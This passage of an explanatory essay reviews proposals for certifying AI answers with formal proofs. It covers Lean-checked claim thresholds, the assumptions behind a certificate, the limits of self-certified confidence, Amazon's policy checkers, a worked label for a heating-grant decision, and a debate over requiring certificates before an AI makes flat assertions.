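3. A fixed rule labels the claim "supported", "contradicted", "contested" if the evidence points strongly both ways, or "unknown" if it points strongly in neither direction.
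4. The system releases the answer only if supported claims have enough of the total weight, and contradicted and contested claims together have little enough.

Lean checks the last two steps. If an answer has 20 claims of equal weight, 19 supported and one contradicted, then 95% of the weight is supported and 5% is contradicted. A 2% limit on contradictions would block the answer, but a 10% limit would let it through, even if the contradicted claim is about a patient's kidneys. The proof covers the comparison with the limit, but a person has to choose the limit and decide which claims deserve extra weight.

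In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, this method caught every planted contradiction and blocked 6.4% of good answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of good answers to catch them all. The comparison is encouraging, but the author had revised the hypotheses after earlier rounds, and planted contradictions may be easier to spot than natural ones. The method also can't catch a false claim that agrees with false documents.

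The system can release the largest part of an answer that passes instead of blocking the whole answer. This is useful for a report with one bad figure. In the medical answer, removing the claim about kidney function but keeping the recommendation would be dangerous, so the rules must also require the system to remove anything that depends on a removed claim.

### Four kinds of assumption

The same paper sorts the assumptions behind a certificate into four kinds:

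- Kernel assumptions are Lean's three standard axioms.
- Mathematical assumptions are known theorems that nobody has yet connected to the Lean code in the required form.
- Cryptographic assumptions include the assumption that nobody can find two different files with the same hash.
- Machine or human judgements include the verdict that a passage supports a claim.

Adding the missing proof removes an assumption of the second kind. Formalising the hash function would not by itself remove the third kind, because a formal description doesn't prove that different files with the same hash are hard to find. Nobody has proved this for any hash function in common use, so the paper's prediction that formalisation will remove the third kind is too optimistic.

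The fourth kind is permanent. The paper's code relies on five such judgements: which rewordings keep a text's meaning, whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim, whether a list of claims captures the whole answer, how likely each step of an argument is to be right, and whether repeated samples from a model are independent. The paper specifies what evidence an organisation should keep for each. For example, the organisation should test the judgement about support on examples labelled by experts in the same field, and repeat the test every month and whenever it changes the model or the documents.

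A certificate that lists no assumptions can still miss a lot. The paper's proofs about AI agents use no axioms. They establish that an action meets conditions written in advance, such as that a file is in a folder the agent may change. In a test on a closed-off file system, the method blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, short of its 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no harmless deletions. The remaining third of unsafe actions got through because the written conditions didn't cover them, and the log showed which conditions needed extending.

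A certificate about rewording is useful only if changing a text's meaning moves its numerical encoding further than a harmless rewording does. In another test, this was true for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short, deliberately difficult questions. An organisation would have to run this test on its own users' questions before relying on the certificate.

### Why a system can't certify its own confidence

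A label could report a confidence score for each judgement, but someone has to show that the score is calibrated, meaning that claims given 90% are right about 90% of the time. The paper conjectures that no system can prove this about its own scores without either outside examples whose right answers are known or an assumption about the cases it will meet.

A system might see identical scans in two hospitals and give them identical scores of 90%. In one hospital it is right nine times out of ten, and in the other, where the disease is rarer, five times out of ten. The system has the same information in both places, so if it could prove in the first hospital that its scores are accurate, it could produce the same proof in the second, where they are not. The paper calls the general statement a conjecture because its author hasn't proved it rigorously.

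Outside data help, but only for similar cases. If experts check 1,000 answers chosen at random from those with a score of 90% and find 900 right, the true rate is probably between 88% and 92%. That result is weak evidence about next year's patients if the hospital buys a new scanner.

### Policy checkers in use

Companies already use formal methods for claims in the second group. Amazon's Cedar is a language for rules about who may use which files and services, and Amazon has verified it with Lean. A system that uses Cedar can approve or deny a request in under a millisecond. Other software supplies the inputs as structured facts, such as a user's role, so no language model has to interpret a sentence.

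Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025, assess what a chatbot tells people about a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which the chatbot's operator can review and test. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into the same logic. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or depends on facts nobody has supplied.

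Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", but a customer with a vaguely written policy may do worse. Even at 99%, a company that checks a million answers would get about 10,000 wrong results. The solver is the reliable part, and most of the risk lies in translation, as it does when AI systems translate mathematics into Lean. A correct result also doesn't establish that the passenger cancelled in time.

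### A label for a benefit decision

A good label for a mixed answer separates what the checker proved from what somebody assumed, and names who vouches for each assumption. Suppose a household qualifies for a heating grant if its monthly income is at most £1,500 plus £400 for each child, and its savings are below £10,000. An AI system tells a family with two children, a monthly income of £2,150 and savings of £6,200 that they qualify. Their income limit is £2,300.

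| Part of the answer | Status | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| £2,150 is at most £2,300, and £6,200 is below £10,000 | Proved | The checker |
| The formal rule matches the current regulations | Assumed | The agency's legal department |
| The AI system read the documents correctly | Assumed | The agency, which tests the system every month |
| The family's regular income is £2,150 | Assumed | The employer, through a payslip |
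| A one-off overtime payment of £200 doesn't count as income | Assumed | A named caseworker |
| Savings are £6,200 | Assumed | The bank, through a statement |
| Two children live in the household | Assumed | The applicant |

The proved part is the least likely to be wrong and the easiest to check by hand. A label that said only "verified" would omit the risk that one of the six assumptions is wrong. If each has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, that risk is at most 12%, whether or not the errors are independent.

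The label should also identify the assumptions that matter most. The family is £150 under the income limit, so the answer changes if the overtime payment counts as income, but a £1,000 error in the savings figure would make no difference. A caseworker with only ten minutes should therefore check the overtime rule first.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* proposes a similar label, called a Universal Assurance Card. It gives one of four verdicts: certified, partial, residue (the part of the answer that passed) or abstain. Each organisation decides which verdicts to accept for each purpose. When the paper appeared, the card had been designed but not yet implemented in compiled Lean code, and its two worked examples used invented numbers. The author recommends certificates only where a mistake costs about ten times as much as the check, which would include many benefit decisions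 but not most conversations.

People may also ignore labels. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. The overtime question should therefore appear beside the verdict rather than in an attachment.

### Should machines need a certificate to make flat assertions?

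Jülich proposes a stricter rule for matters such as health, legal status and public debate. An AI system could flatly assert or deny a claim only if it had a certificate that auditors could check and the public could challenge. Otherwise it would have to answer "undetermined" and give the reason, such as missing evidence, conflicting evidence or not enough computing time.

Jülich uses "certificate" more broadly than computer scientists do, to include official records and institutional findings. In the main example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption over oil leases. The published standard requires, among other things, a benefit worth at least $500,000. At first, the records show only that the benefit was worth between $300,000 and $800,000, and no institution has found that it was given in exchange for the leases, so the answer is "undetermined".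 Later, a congressional committee finds that it was, and new records narrow the value to between $760,000 and $840,000. The chatbot may then assert that the secretary's conduct meets the standard, though a citizen who accepts all the evidence can still question who chose the $500,000 threshold.

The third answer, "undetermined", is necessary because certificates can't always cover both "yes" and "no". For programs, this follows from Rice's theorem. Without the third answer, a system facing such gaps has to give some verdicts without certificates, treat a lack of evidence as proof of the opposite, or refuse hard cases as out of scope. Refusing hard cases can make a system look more decisive than it is. A chatbot's rate of "undetermined" answers may fall because it found better records or because its owner excluded every question about Congress.

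Jülich's rule covers only some subjects and accepts institutional findings, so it would still allow some answers outside the two formal groups. But it would remove many useful ones. Suppose someone describes chest pain that spreads to one arm. Nobody can certify a heart attack from a text message, and the rule also forbids a hedged answer that still works as a verdict. The system could still tell the person to call an ambulance, since advice about what to do is separate from what the system may assert. For less urgent problems, though, people often want a doctor's informed guess, and a well-tested system's guess can be useful too.

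The rule also makes accusations harder to deny than to support. A system can assert corruption after finding one official act and one payment that fit the standard, but it can deny corruption only by ruling out every possible combination. An honest official could therefore remain "undetermined" for years, which many readers would take as a hint of guilt. Jülich recognises this and suggests also evaluating specific allegations, such as a particular payment for a particular lease, which one good record can refute. That helps when an accuser gives details, but vague rumours would remain undetermined.

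Jülich's argument is strongest where an institution uses a machine's statement against someone, because that person needs to know what to challenge. It is weaker for advice that people ask for and can ignore. A label showing which parts are proved and which are judgement would be a less burdensome way to protect those people, provided they read it.

An "undetermined" result has consequences even in official decisions. Jülich describes a benefits office that must decide by a legal deadline while its system still has no answer. This is more likely to happen to people with poor records. For the heating grant, a parent who works for cash may have no payslip, so the system can't establish an income that a salaried parent can prove in seconds. Jülich wants offices to track such differences between groups and guarantee a quick route to a human decision. The office also needs a rule for the meantime.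 It could pay the grant and ask for the money back if the family proves ineligible, or it could withhold the grant and leave some eligible families without heating.
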